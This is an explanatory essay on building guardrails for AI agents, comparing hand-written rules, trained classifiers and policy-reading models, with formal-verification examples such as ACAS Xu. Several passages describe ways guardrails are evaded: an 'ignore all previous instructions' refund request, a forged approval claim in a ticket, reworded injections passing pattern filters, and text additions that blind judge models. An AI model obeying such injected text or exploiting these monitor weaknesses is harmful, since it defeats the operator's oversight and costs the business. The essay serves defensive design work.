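# When to Learn an AI Guardrail and When to Write It from the Specification

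## What a guardrail is and what it can be built from

A guardrail is a check outside an AI model that decides whether a user's message, the model's answer, or an action the model proposes may go through. It can allow the item, block it, or escalate it to a person. Companies put guardrails around large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because they cannot rely on the model to follow every business rule, and because they can test and replace a separate check without changing the model.

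A programmer can write the conditions for that check by hand, or a machine-learning system can derive them from examples that people have labelled. More recently, developers have also begun to give a language model the written policy and ask it to judge each case. Whether learning a guardrail is better than writing one depends at least as much on the policy as on the technology.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes two common positions for a guardrail. An input guard reads the user's message before the main model does and stops, for example, attempts to talk the model out of its instructions. An output guard reads the answer and catches harmful replies to innocent-looking requests. A third position is possible with an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that do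 things like issue a refund or cancel an order. There, a guardrail can inspect each proposed call before the program runs.

A guardrail's position determines which actions it checks. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the company's software for building agents runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. Neither would check a refund issued by an agent in the middle, so OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect. The software also handles escalation by pausing the run before a sensitive call and resuming it once a person has approved or rejected the call.

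### A refund agent with two clauses

Take a shop whose customer-service agent can write to customers and issue refunds. Its policy, the statement in ordinary language of what is and is not allowed, has two clauses:

- no refund above $500 without a recorded manager approval;
- no message that pressures a distressed customer.

The problems of this invented shop are real. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives the example of a user who tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000, and it lists large refunds among the actions an agent should refer to a person until it has proved reliable.

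The refund clause fits on one line:

`allow refund if amount <= 500 or manager_approval_on_record(order, amount)`

The second condition is the hard one, since it has to be checked against a record that neither the customer nor the agent can write to. For example, in one task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the support ticket contains a comment in which the customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. A guardrail that accepted the conversation as evidence would approve the refund. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a formal policy. The system accepts confirmations only from a trusted source, ties each one to the exact action proposed, and lets it count only once.

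An approval is also an earlier event, and some rule languages cannot take earlier events into account. InfoQ (2026) explains that Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, evaluates each request on its own, so the same request always gets the same answer regardless of what came before. AWS has since added a second language, Dogwood, for conditions on sequences of events. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares came within the previous hour. Dogwood's history covers only one session, and its time window is at most 24 hours, so a manager's approval on Monday would not count for a refund on Wednesday unless the shop kept its own record.

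Writing the line of code forces decisions that the English sentence leaves open, such as whether one approval covers two refunds, or whether two $300 refunds on the same order count as $600. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has patterns for running totals and for approvals that cover only one transfer, so the code is easy to write once somebody has decided. It is also easy to get slightly wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" but enforces it with the condition `amount < 500`, which excludes a refund of exactly $500.

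No such line exists for the other clause, because the shop's database has no field for "distressed" or "pressures". A reminder that an offer ends tonight is ordinary salesmanship to one customer and pressure to another who has just written about a death in the family. A programmer can code a substitute, such as a list of forbidden phrases, but that is a different rule from the one in the policy.

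### Three ways to build the check

A hand-written rule is a condition that a person codes and a program evaluates at run time, always giving the same verdict on the same input. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that evaluates these conditions at a gateway outside the agent's code, which every tool request must pass through. When the policy changes, somebody edits the conditions and checks how they combine with the rest. In Cedar, for instance, a request is denied by default if no rule permits it, and one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions.

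For free text, the conditions are usually word patterns, which are brittle. In a demonstration published by Red Hat, a software company, in September 2026, Rob Geada wrote some 35 patterns to catch prompt injection, which means slipping a model instructions that override its own. The patterns handled five obvious prompts correctly, but let through four reworded attacks and blocked four innocent questions, including one from a user trying to enter recovery mode on a laptop. A small trained classifier got 12 of the same 13 prompts right. It took about 90 milliseconds per prompt, compared with about 6 for a one-pattern check. Geada picked the prompts to expose the weaknesses of patterns, so the score illustrates the failure but doesn't measure how common it is.

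A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples, so its numerical weights encode the boundary between what is allowed and what is forbidden. People supply the examples and the labels. For *Bielik Guard*, a safety classifier for Polish, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 1,500 volunteers, who gave over 60,000 ratings to 6,885 texts. At run time the classifier gives each new text a score for each category of harm, and a cut-off turns the score into a verdict. The policy is not used at that stage. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces a model that does read policies, says a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". If the shop decides that mentioning a deadline no longer counts as pressure, it has to relabel the affected examples and train the classifier again. It can avoid retraining only when it wants the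 classifier to be stricter or more lenient overall, because it can do that by moving the cut-off.

A policy-reading model is a language model that receives the policy together with the case and returns a verdict. Its attraction is that a shop can change the policy by editing the text, but the verdict does not always change to match. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a policy and deleted the broken rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned at length first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply supplied policies, changed its verdict in 36%. These are small models, but a shop should still rerun its tests after every edit. Guardrails that reasoned at length also ran more than ten times slower in the *LPG* measurements.

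Larger models have trouble with long policies too. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to name every rule that a conversation violated. The best, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or attached conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts that the model could not have been trained on. Naming the exact set is a stricter test than deciding whether to allow or block, so these figures cannot be read as error rates for a working filter.

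Real systems mix the methods. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a language model classifies a user's post, and hard rules then change the verdict to "block" if the post contains an email address, a phone number or a banned word. The rules can only make the verdict stricter, and the log keeps the model's original reasoning. In AWS's service, a hand-written rule can use a score from a content-safety check as one of its conditions. The shop could code the refund clause, train a classifier for the pressure clause, and use a rule to set what happens above a given score.

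### Levels of specification

A builder's materials depend on what the organisation already has. Often it has only an unwritten sense of what is wrong. Experienced support staff, for example, can recognise a bad message without being able to name the rule it breaks. A written policy puts part of that sense into words. A set of labelled cases records verdicts on particular messages. These verdicts may settle questions that the policy leaves open, but a person or model still has to extend them to new kinds of message. A formal specification states the required behaviour precisely enough for a machine to test.

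*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, ranks specifications from level 0, no specification at all, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. Human judges who go by intuition are at level 1. Natural language interpreted by an opaque AI system is at level 2, which is where a policy-reading model belongs. Level 3 covers hand-written formal specifications of limited properties, such as the refund clause. The pressure clause can probably reach level 4 at best, where the overall statement is in logic but a neural network supplies the meaning of a word like "distressed". The proposal discusses a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about the edge cases even when they know the facts.

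Real policies span these levels. Sankar and colleagues started from the written policies for retail, airline and telecom agents in τ²-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, and formalised only the part that a check on tool calls can enforce. The result was 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. An automated tool drafted the definitions and people corrected them by hand; two rules ended up stricter than the text. With the guardrail on, no call that the formal policy forbids went through. A language model that judged the same agents against the full written policies still found a forbidden call in 5.6% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without the guardrail. The researchers treat that judge as approximate because it can overlook evidence that the guardrail checks. Still, their proof covers only the Lean rules, not the written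 policies they were drawn from. It also does not resolve the verification paradox, the argument that anyone with a formal specification complete enough to verify a learned guardrail could run the specification instead.

### Misses, false blocks and rare violations

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of real violations it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted cases it stops. The shop can't work out from these two rates alone how often a block is right, because that also depends on how rare violations are.

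Suppose the agent writes 100,000 messages a day and 0.5% of them violate the pressure clause. The shop installs a filter with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 2%.

| | Violations | Permitted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Written per day | 500 | 99,500 |
| Stopped | 450 | 1,990 |
| Let through | 50 | 97,510 |

The filter stops 2,440 messages, and 450 of those blocks (about 18%) are correct. If a person spent one minute on each stopped message, the shop would need about five full-time reviewers. Catching the remaining 50 violations would raise the proportion of correct blocks only to 20%. Most blocks are wrong because the false-block rate applies to 99,500 messages, while the miss rate applies to only 500.

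*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict rare violence, states the general condition. Write π for the share of cases that are violations, s for the share of violations the tool flags (one minus the miss rate) and q for the false-block rate. Then

share of blocks that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q)

and this reaches one half only if s/q is at least (1 − π)/π. When 1% of cases are violations, a flag must be 99 times likelier on a violation than on a permitted case. At the shop's 0.5% the factor is 199, and its filter manages 0.9/0.02, or 45. To be right in half its blocks at the same miss rate, it would need a false-block rate of about 0.45%.

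Differences of that size occur in practice. Wróbel and colleagues ran seven classifiers on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users. The best, one of their own, had a false-block rate of 0.63%, and 78% of its flags were right. Llama Guard 3 1B, a multilingual model from Meta, had a false-block rate of 16.5%, and fewer than 8% of its flags were right. Each model was judged by its own definition of unsafe content, which makes the results harder to compare. Annotators read only the prompts that at least one classifier had flagged, so nobody knows how much all seven missed. Part of the best classifier's precision came from a corrected cut-off for crime-related content, which also raised its miss rate from 30% to 44% on a separate set made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts.

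Published test scores can hide this, since test sets usually contain a far higher share of violations than live traffic does. In one set used to evaluate *Baszta* (2026), another Polish classifier, 43.7% of the texts are harmful. If the shop's traffic had that share of violations, 97% of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

This arithmetic does not apply to the refund clause. If the approval record is accurate and every refund passes through the check, a correctly written rule makes no errors of either kind, however rare the violations. So a shop deciding how to build each guardrail needs to find out four things. The first is whether a usable specification exists or someone could write one with reasonable effort. The second is how vague its wording is, and whether two experienced employees would give the same verdict on the same message. The third is how much work it will take to edit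 the rules, or to collect new labels and retrain, as products and customers change over the years. The fourth is whether anyone can verify that the finished guardrail obeys the clause on every possible input, or only that it did well on a sample.

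## Whether a formal specification makes learning redundant

A shop that can write its refund clause in one line has no obvious reason to train a classifier for it. The verification paradox extends that thought to every learned guardrail:

1. To verify a learned guardrail fully, someone must prove that it gives the correct verdict on every possible input.
2. The proof needs a formal specification that settles the correct verdict for every possible input.
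3. A computer can run such a specification as a guardrail.
4. Therefore anyone who can fully verify a learned guardrail has no need of it, and anyone who needs it cannot fully verify it.

The argument is stronger for guardrails than for most software. Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. A few lines of code can test whether a list is in alphabetical order, for example, but they don't sort the list. A guardrail has only three possible answers, so a program that can test whether a verdict is correct can try "allow", "block" and "escalate" in turn and return the one that passes.

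All of this applies only to people who have a specification. Leucker (2020), in *Formal verification of neural networks?*, argues that machine learning is popular because the tasks people use it for have no formal specification. Traditional verification, which compares a program with its specification, is then the wrong tool. Developers need validation, meaning evidence that they built the right thing, and Leucker adds that formal evidence of this still requires formalising the informal requirements. If Leucker is right, the paradox is sound but seldom matters, because most people who train classifiers have no specification to run. But this is a broad claim about why machine learning became popular, and at least one well-known neural network, built for aircraft, is an exception.

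*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines the consequences for car makers. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive software, assumes that developers specify a component's safety requirements completely and check each stage of the design against the previous one. For a component that has to detect pedestrians, Salay and Czarnecki ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Rules capture only part of such a category, and the rest has to come from examples.

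Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set can't serve as the specification. A specification covers cases that nobody has collected, possibly infinitely many, while a training set is a finite list that may not represent what the system will meet on the road. The training set also tends to contain few dangerous cases, because they are rare. Training can't count as verification either, since it fits the model to those same examples. In the shop, 5,000 labelled messages specify the verdicts for those messages only, and the verdict on any other message depends on where the fitted boundary happens to fall.

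Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of the standard's methods remains usable, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If there is no specification but people can read the implementation, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain. If there is a specification but people can't read the model, 97% of the testing methods remain but only 26% of the verification methods. A neural network trained on the pressure clause has neither a specification nor a readable implementation. Readability helps even without a specification. People can spot bad logic in a readable pedestrian classifier because everyone is familiar with pedestrians, and experienced support staff could do the same with a readable list of pressure cues.

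### What has to be true of the specification

A specification makes learning redundant only if it is complete, correct, stable, quick enough to evaluate in time, and defined in terms of things the guardrail can observe. The refund clause largely meets these conditions, but the pressure clause falls well short of most of them. What learning can contribute depends on which condition fails.

The shop could formalise part of the pressure clause, with a rule such as "no message to a customer who has reported a death in the family may mention a deadline", but the rule would be incomplete. It doesn't cover a message implying that the same customer is being unreasonable. A classifier can judge such messages by generalising from labelled ones, but its verdicts aren't guaranteed to be correct. It is also hard to define which inputs a complete specification should cover. *Neural Network Verification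 is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network's behaviour matters only on inputs it will meet, but that in most cases no mathematical definition separates those inputs from the rest. The usual workaround is to specify behaviour in a small region around each training example, which makes the specification depend on the training data.

A formal rule can easily differ from the sentence it came from, as AWS's refund condition did when it wrongly excluded a refund of exactly $500. Proving that a guardrail matched that condition would have proved that the guardrail made the same mistake. Labelled cases can help reveal such mistakes because they provide separate evidence of what the shop wants. Suppose a classifier trained on managers' past decisions keeps flagging pairs of $300 refunds on one order, which the hand-written rule allows. Either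 the classifier or the rule could be wrong, since managers make mistakes too, but the shop would know to check those cases.

A guardrail can apply a specification directly only if it can observe what the specification describes. Even if a psychologist gave the shop an exact definition of distress, the guardrail couldn't apply it, because it receives text and the definition concerns a state of mind. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related problem, the "embedding gap", in which the surrounding program works with the objects of the problem while the network takes in and returns lists of numbers that represent them. Learning can provide an estimate of what the guardrail can't observe. If a hand-written rule acts on a classifier's distress score, the shop can prove that the rule always fires above the cut-off, but not that the customers above it are the distressed ones.

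Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, recommend writing the specification for the whole system instead of the learned part. Nobody has to define what a pedestrian looks like in order to require that a moving car keep its distance from every object. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the requirement for an automatic braking system as

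G [vehicle moving ⇒ distance(vehicle, obstacle) > Δ]

where G means "at all times" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula is exact, yet it can't replace the network, because the car still has to find the obstacle in a camera image. Nor does it yield a specification for the network. The constraints that these researchers derived from such formulas only guide a search for failures. The refund agent is an easier case. "No large refund without a matching approval record" is also a requirement on the whole system, and the shop can enforce it at the gateway without specifying anything about the language model.

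A formal specification can settle every case and still be too slow to use as the guardrail. The shop might define pressure by procedure, so that a message breaks the clause if two of three senior staff say so after reading the customer's full history. This takes perhaps half an hour of staff time per message. A classifier trained on the panel's verdicts can imitate it in milliseconds, and the panel can keep judging a sample of messages to measure how often the classifier is wrong.

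**Stable.** A specification may become wrong within months, and any proof based on it then no longer shows that the guardrail does what it should. Learning helps with only some of these changes. It isn't needed when the shop lowers its refund limit, because somebody can edit the number. It may help when customers start expressing distress in new slang, if fresh labels are easier to get than a new definition.

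### ACAS Xu: a complete table and the network that replaced it

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Like a guardrail on an AI model, it chooses from a short list, and its designers had a complete specification of when to give each advisory.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how engineers produced the specification. They modelled encounters between two aircraft, assigned penalties to collisions and disruptive alerts, and computed a score for each advisory in each situation. Seven quantities define a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The full table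 of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. The engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, to 120 million situations and 600 million scores, which still took up more than 2 gigabytes. At run time, the system looks up the nearest situation in the table and issues the advisory with the best score.

An ordinary computer could have run this specification easily, but certified aircraft hardware couldn't hold it, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. The engineers needed something below about 120 megabytes, so they trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network took up 2.4 megabytes, and its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of situations, or about 2.4 million. The best alternative they tried, decision trees of up to 100 megabytes, differed in more than 6%.

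Ordinary training would not have been accurate enough, because the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores and a small numerical error can turn the aircraft the wrong way. A network trained with a standard measure of error reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. Julian and colleagues penalised errors more heavily when they could change the choice of advisory, which raised the figure to 90–94%. A single network was also 50 times slower than the table, so they split it into 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and vertical timing. Together, these ran 3% faster than the table.

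In 10 million simulated encounters, an updated table led to 14.7 near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters. The first set of 45 networks led to 18.5, but after two changes to the training data the rate fell to 14.5, about the same as the table's. In an earlier simulation, the single large network had done better than its table, at 12.7 against 15.5. Julian and colleagues attribute such gains to the network's smooth output, which handles situations between the table's entries better than using the nearest entry does. A learned copy can therefore be less faithful to the specification and still serve its purpose better.

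#### What researchers verified, and against what

Because the table was complete, Julian and colleagues could compare the large network with it in every listed situation, which is how they got the figure of 2.02%. But real encounters fall between the listed situations, and there are infinitely many of them.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checks that larger space with a solver. The solver treats a network as linear equations joined by simple switches, each of which passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. It searches for an input that breaks a stated property, and if it can rule out every input, the property holds. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 switches, yet one property took about 110 hours of computing across 41 networks, and the solver timed out on four more.

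The researchers tested ten properties. Two of them state that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within set ranges, and these held on all 42 networks tested. Another held on one network and failed on 35, and the researchers then decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the property was at fault. A further search found an input on which a network broke the property being tested and disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. The solver could not have determined whether the property or the network was at fault.

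None of the ten properties gives the right advisory in every situation, so they could not have guided an aircraft on their own. They also don't establish that the aircraft will avoid a collision, which depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested for collisions directly. They assumed perfect sensors, instant response to advisories and an intruder flying in a straight line. Working backwards from collisions, they usually needed no more than a minute to find a route that began at a safe position. In one case, the aircraft was moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path.

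Bak and Tran could not prove the system safe over the aircraft's full range of speeds, 100 to 1,200 feet per second, but they proved it safe for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 and for one fixed pair of speeds, 200 for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Both proofs cover only a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid. Bak and Tran ran the networks but not the table, so their result doesn't show that compression caused the collisions. Their work still shows the value of a formal search. For aircraft losing vertical separation, 150 million random simulations found no collision with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.

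#### An exact alternative

The table can also be shrunk without learning. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) rewrote it as binary decision diagrams, flow charts of yes-or-no questions that store identical branches only once. Their version of the logic has five tables of 944 megabytes. Each diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes and gives exactly the same advisory as its table in all of the nearly 90 million situations. The networks need only about 0.5 megabytes per table, but they were on average at least 25 times slower than the diagrams on the small aircraft computers tested.

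Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of "clear of conflict" situations but in only 57–70% of those that called for a turn. These figures look much worse than those from 2018, but part of the difference may come from the tables. Five tables of nearly 90 million situations cannot be the single table of 120 million that the 2018 paper describes, so the networks were probably compared with a later version than the one they had learned. The gap between the two kinds of situation still shows that overall accuracy can mislead, because most situations need no action and a network can score well overall while doing badly on the ones that do.

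With an exact diagram, one can check a property by testing whether any situation breaks it. Four of the ten properties failed on at least one table, including some that Katz and colleagues had proved for particular networks. The engineers' properties and the table, both formal accounts of what the aircraft should do, therefore contradicted each other. Boniol and colleagues ask which of them should count as the truth, a question that cannot be settled by proof.

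ACAS Xu is a counterexample to the paradox as a general rule, because learning was useful for several years even though a complete specification existed. It was useful only because it saved memory, and the exact diagrams have now removed most of that advantage. The networks can still help when several intruders approach at once. The system then has to combine the scores for each intruder, which the networks can supply but the diagrams can't, because they store only the chosen advisory.

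### Properties that do not determine the verdict

The paradox concerns full verification. Much of the practical work on neural networks checks partial properties, which constrain the verdicts without settling them. The most common is local robustness, the requirement that small changes of input do not flip the verdict. Cordeiro and colleagues write it, for a network f and a given input x̂, as

for every x: if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

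where the bars measure distance and ε and δ are small numbers. Nobody could run this formula in place of the network, since a guardrail that blocked every message would satisfy it perfectly. It says how verdicts on neighbouring inputs must relate and nothing about which verdict is right. Examples alone can't teach it either, because it covers inputs that are in no data set. A shop that wants robustness therefore has to state it as a requirement, even for a guardrail that it otherwise learns entirely from labels.

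Seshia and colleagues collect other properties of this kind in their survey of specifications for neural networks. Monotonicity requires the output to move in one direction as an input rises. For example, if a bank's model approves one applicant, it should approve another who has a higher income and is otherwise the same. Invariance requires the same output for equivalent inputs. Some fairness properties compare similar individuals, and others compare rates across populations. The shop could require that changing a customer's name or order number never changes the verdict on a message, and that adding a threat never turns "block" into "allow". It can test both requirements without defining pressure.

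Robustness is easy to over-apply, though. A correct check on the refund clause must change its verdict between $500 and $500.01, so requiring robustness there would conflict with the policy. In text, adding the word "not" is a small change that can reverse the meaning. Seshia and colleagues therefore want robustness defined by similarity of meaning, and they acknowledge that much work remains on how to describe that similarity.

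Other partial properties do determine a verdict for some inputs. One example is "Block any message that mentions a deadline to a customer who has reported a death in the family." The paradox applies to those inputs. If the shop can state the condition precisely and observe it, it does better to run the rule as an override than to train a classifier and then try to prove that it complies. The classifier then handles only the messages that no such rule covers. Researchers have obtained some kinds of proof for guardrail classifiers themselves, but this is harder because the input is language instead of five numbers.

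### Specifications learned from examples

If nobody has written a specification, a computer might derive one from examples. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys methods that do this in linear temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of events with operators such as "next", "until" and "always". The user supplies sequences that the formula must accept and sequences that it must reject, and the program looks for the smallest formula that sorts them correctly. One family of methods uses a logic solver to check whether any formula of size one fits, then size two, and so on, so the first formula it finds is the smallest.

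The condition on size is needed because, without it, a program can always produce a formula that lists the differences between the accepted and rejected examples. That formula sorts those examples perfectly but does not generalise to new ones.

Small formulas can be wrong too. Let A stand for a manager's approval, R for a refund above $500 and M for a message, and suppose the shop supplies one permitted sequence, A R, and two forbidden ones, R and R A. The smallest formula that fits is "A", meaning that the first event is an approval. As a guardrail, it would reject every conversation that opens with a message. If the shop fixes that by adding M A R to the permitted sequences, the smallest formula becomes "not R", meaning that the first event is not a refund. This accepts M R, a message followed by a refund that nobody approved. To exclude it, somebody has to think of adding M R to the forbidden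 sequences, and anyone who thinks of that more or less knows the rule already.

Some labels in real records are wrong, so the program can look for a small formula that misclassifies as few examples as possible. The records may also contain no forbidden examples, as in a shop where nobody has yet paid out an unapproved refund. When every example is permitted, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which allows everything. As one remedy, Neider and Roy describe setting a limit on size and looking for a formula so strict that no other formula within the limit both fits the examples and implies it. The resulting guardrail may block anything unfamiliar.

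Mining therefore doesn't resolve the paradox. A mined formula is explicit, so the shop can run it and doesn't need a neural network for the same job. But the formula is itself a learned guardrail, so the shop still faces its original question of whether the guardrail is correct. Using the formula to verify a classifier trained on the same examples would show only that the two agree, and both could have learned the same mistake from the labels. The formula's advantage is that a person can read "the first event is not a refund" and immediately see what is wrong with it, which nobody can do with a few thousand weights. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose mining only as a source of "likely" specifications for testing a learned component, and they keep the exact specification at the level of the whole system.

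### How much formal verification can deliver

Sceptics think the emphasis on proof is misplaced even where a specification exists. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, argues that the difficulty lies in the gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far too many for current verification tools. Proofs that treat a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact may not hold for the program that actually runs. Katz and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own solver cannot strictly guarantee its results, because it uses rounded arithmetic for speed.

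Hatfield-Dodds also criticises *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes to prove AI systems safe relative to a specification and a mathematical model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds argues that this only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches the world. The ACAS Xu results partly support this criticism, because Bak and Tran's safety proofs hold for an intruder that flies straight, while real intruders also turn.

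The criticism is strongest against ambitious specifications. Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines prove each sequence safe for humans, which would require biological knowledge that nobody has. A narrower requirement, that the machine refuse every sequence on a fixed list, is easy to specify and still useful, though it doesn't protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list. The shop's two clauses differ in the same way. Supporters of formal methods can also point out that a check can be useful without ending in a proof, since the searches on ACAS Xu found an error in a network and collisions that very large simulations had missed. Hatfield-Dodds wants verification to remain one method among several and is glad to use explicit software wherever it outperforms machine learning, but expects that it often won't.

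Some researchers in formal methods now take a position close to this. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), which covers vehicles and robots that contain large AI models, advises against making the large model the trusted core of the system. It recommends putting explicit interfaces around the model and proving properties of the parts that are small enough. The large models can help by drafting specifications from written requirements, much as an automated tool drafted the Lean rules for customer-service agents in *LEANGUARD*. Zheng and colleagues want independent checks that every draft is well formed and can be satisfied, that each part traces back to a requirement, and that the draft fits the system's observed behaviour. A draft of the refund clause that counted two $300 refunds separately could pass all of these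 checks, because the written policy leaves open whether to add them together.

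## What can be enforced at run time and what can be proved of a classifier

The shop's refund rule sees each action that the agent proposes and can stop it before it takes effect. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of this kind of check. Schneider considered monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a policy, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which have the form "nothing bad has happened so far". A policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a beginning that no continuation can put right:

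if σ ∉ P, then for some i and every continuation τ, σ[1..i]τ ∉ P

where P is the set of permitted runs, σ is a run and σ[1..i] is its first i steps. The limit exists because a monitor can't see the future. If a run might still turn out well, halting it now could mean halting a permitted run.

Both of the shop's clauses are safety properties, because once the agent has paid $700 without approval or sent a message that pressures a distressed customer, nothing it does later undoes the violation. "Every customer who returns an item eventually gets a refund" is not a safety property, because the refund could always arrive later. A ban on treating customers differently by nationality isn't one either, because whether the agent broke it depends on what it would have done for another customer, which one conversation can't show.

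Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. If the shop promises refunds within three days, a missed deadline is a violation that nothing can repair, so the promise is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing the login, but it can't enforce "a delivery within three time units of each request", because it can't prevent time from passing.

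So the pressure clause has the right form, but violations are hard to recognise. Schneider's monitors need a test that a program can compute at every step. Even a simple ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) distinguishes a monitor that can't observe the relevant event from one that observes enough but can't compute the answer. Detecting distress is at least partly a problem of observation, because distress is a state of mind.

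### Exact rules and fallible judges

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to AI agents, whose payments and emails usually can't be taken back. The paper's guardrail, called a gate, receives the actions carried out so far, the proposed action and any scores from judges, models that rate how likely the action is to break the policy. The gate then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. A gate is sound if no sequence of proposals can get a violation past it, and transparent if it never alters a run that complies with the policy.

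Ray proves that a rule-based gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is enough to recognise every permitted beginning of a sequence of actions. That memory consists of a fixed set of states plus stored values and counters. The theorem assumes that the yes-or-no facts supplied to the gate are correct. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient qualifies, as does a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients qualifies only if the gate can be given an error-free classification of whether each email contains personal data.

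The shop could therefore enforce a limit on total refunds per order exactly, with one counter for each order. It is harder to check in advance whether a set of such rules could ever block anything. Ray shows that an algorithm can do this when counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. If the rules can use two counters that also go down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm gives the right answer for every rule set, although the gate can still enforce each of those rules.

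When a fallible judge supplies the facts, the exact guarantee is lost and the best possible result is a trade-off between misses and false blocks. Ray applies a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For each case, take the ratio

P(what the judge sees | violation) / P(what the judge sees | permitted)

and block the cases with the highest ratios first, until the miss rate falls to the chosen level. No other rule using the same information has a lower false-block rate at that miss rate, and neither does any combination of models. The only way past this limit is better information. Both probabilities describe the operator's own cases, so a guardrail can do no more than its ability to tell that operator's violations from that operator's permitted actions, whatever it scored elsewhere.

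An operator can still get a guarantee about missed violations by calibrating the cut-off. The operator has the judge score n labelled violations, then sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To keep the chance of an unsafe conversation below δ when a conversation has H actions, the operator sets the cut-off at the score in position ⌊(n + 1)δ/H⌋ and blocks every action that scores at or above it. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, and only if future violations are statistically interchangeable with the labelled ones. It needs no assumption about how the judge works.

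If the position comes out as zero, the gate has to block everything. A 5% target therefore requires at least 19 labelled violations for single actions and 399 for conversations of 20 actions. Calibrating on whole conversations avoids this increase, but the shop then needs a representative sample of conversations. Ray tested 23 judges on 35 violations, using half of them at a time for calibration, which was too few for the 5% target, so every judge ended up blocking everything. At a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests, so a filter can meet its guarantee on misses and still be unusable.

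The guarantee also weakens when somebody alters the text to make the judge miss unsafe content. If a limited change to what the judge reads can raise its miss rate by at most η, the bound on unsafe conversations rises from δ to δ + Hη. In Ray's test, one fixed addition to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges. Such changes don't affect rules on amounts and revoked access because those rules don't use the judge.

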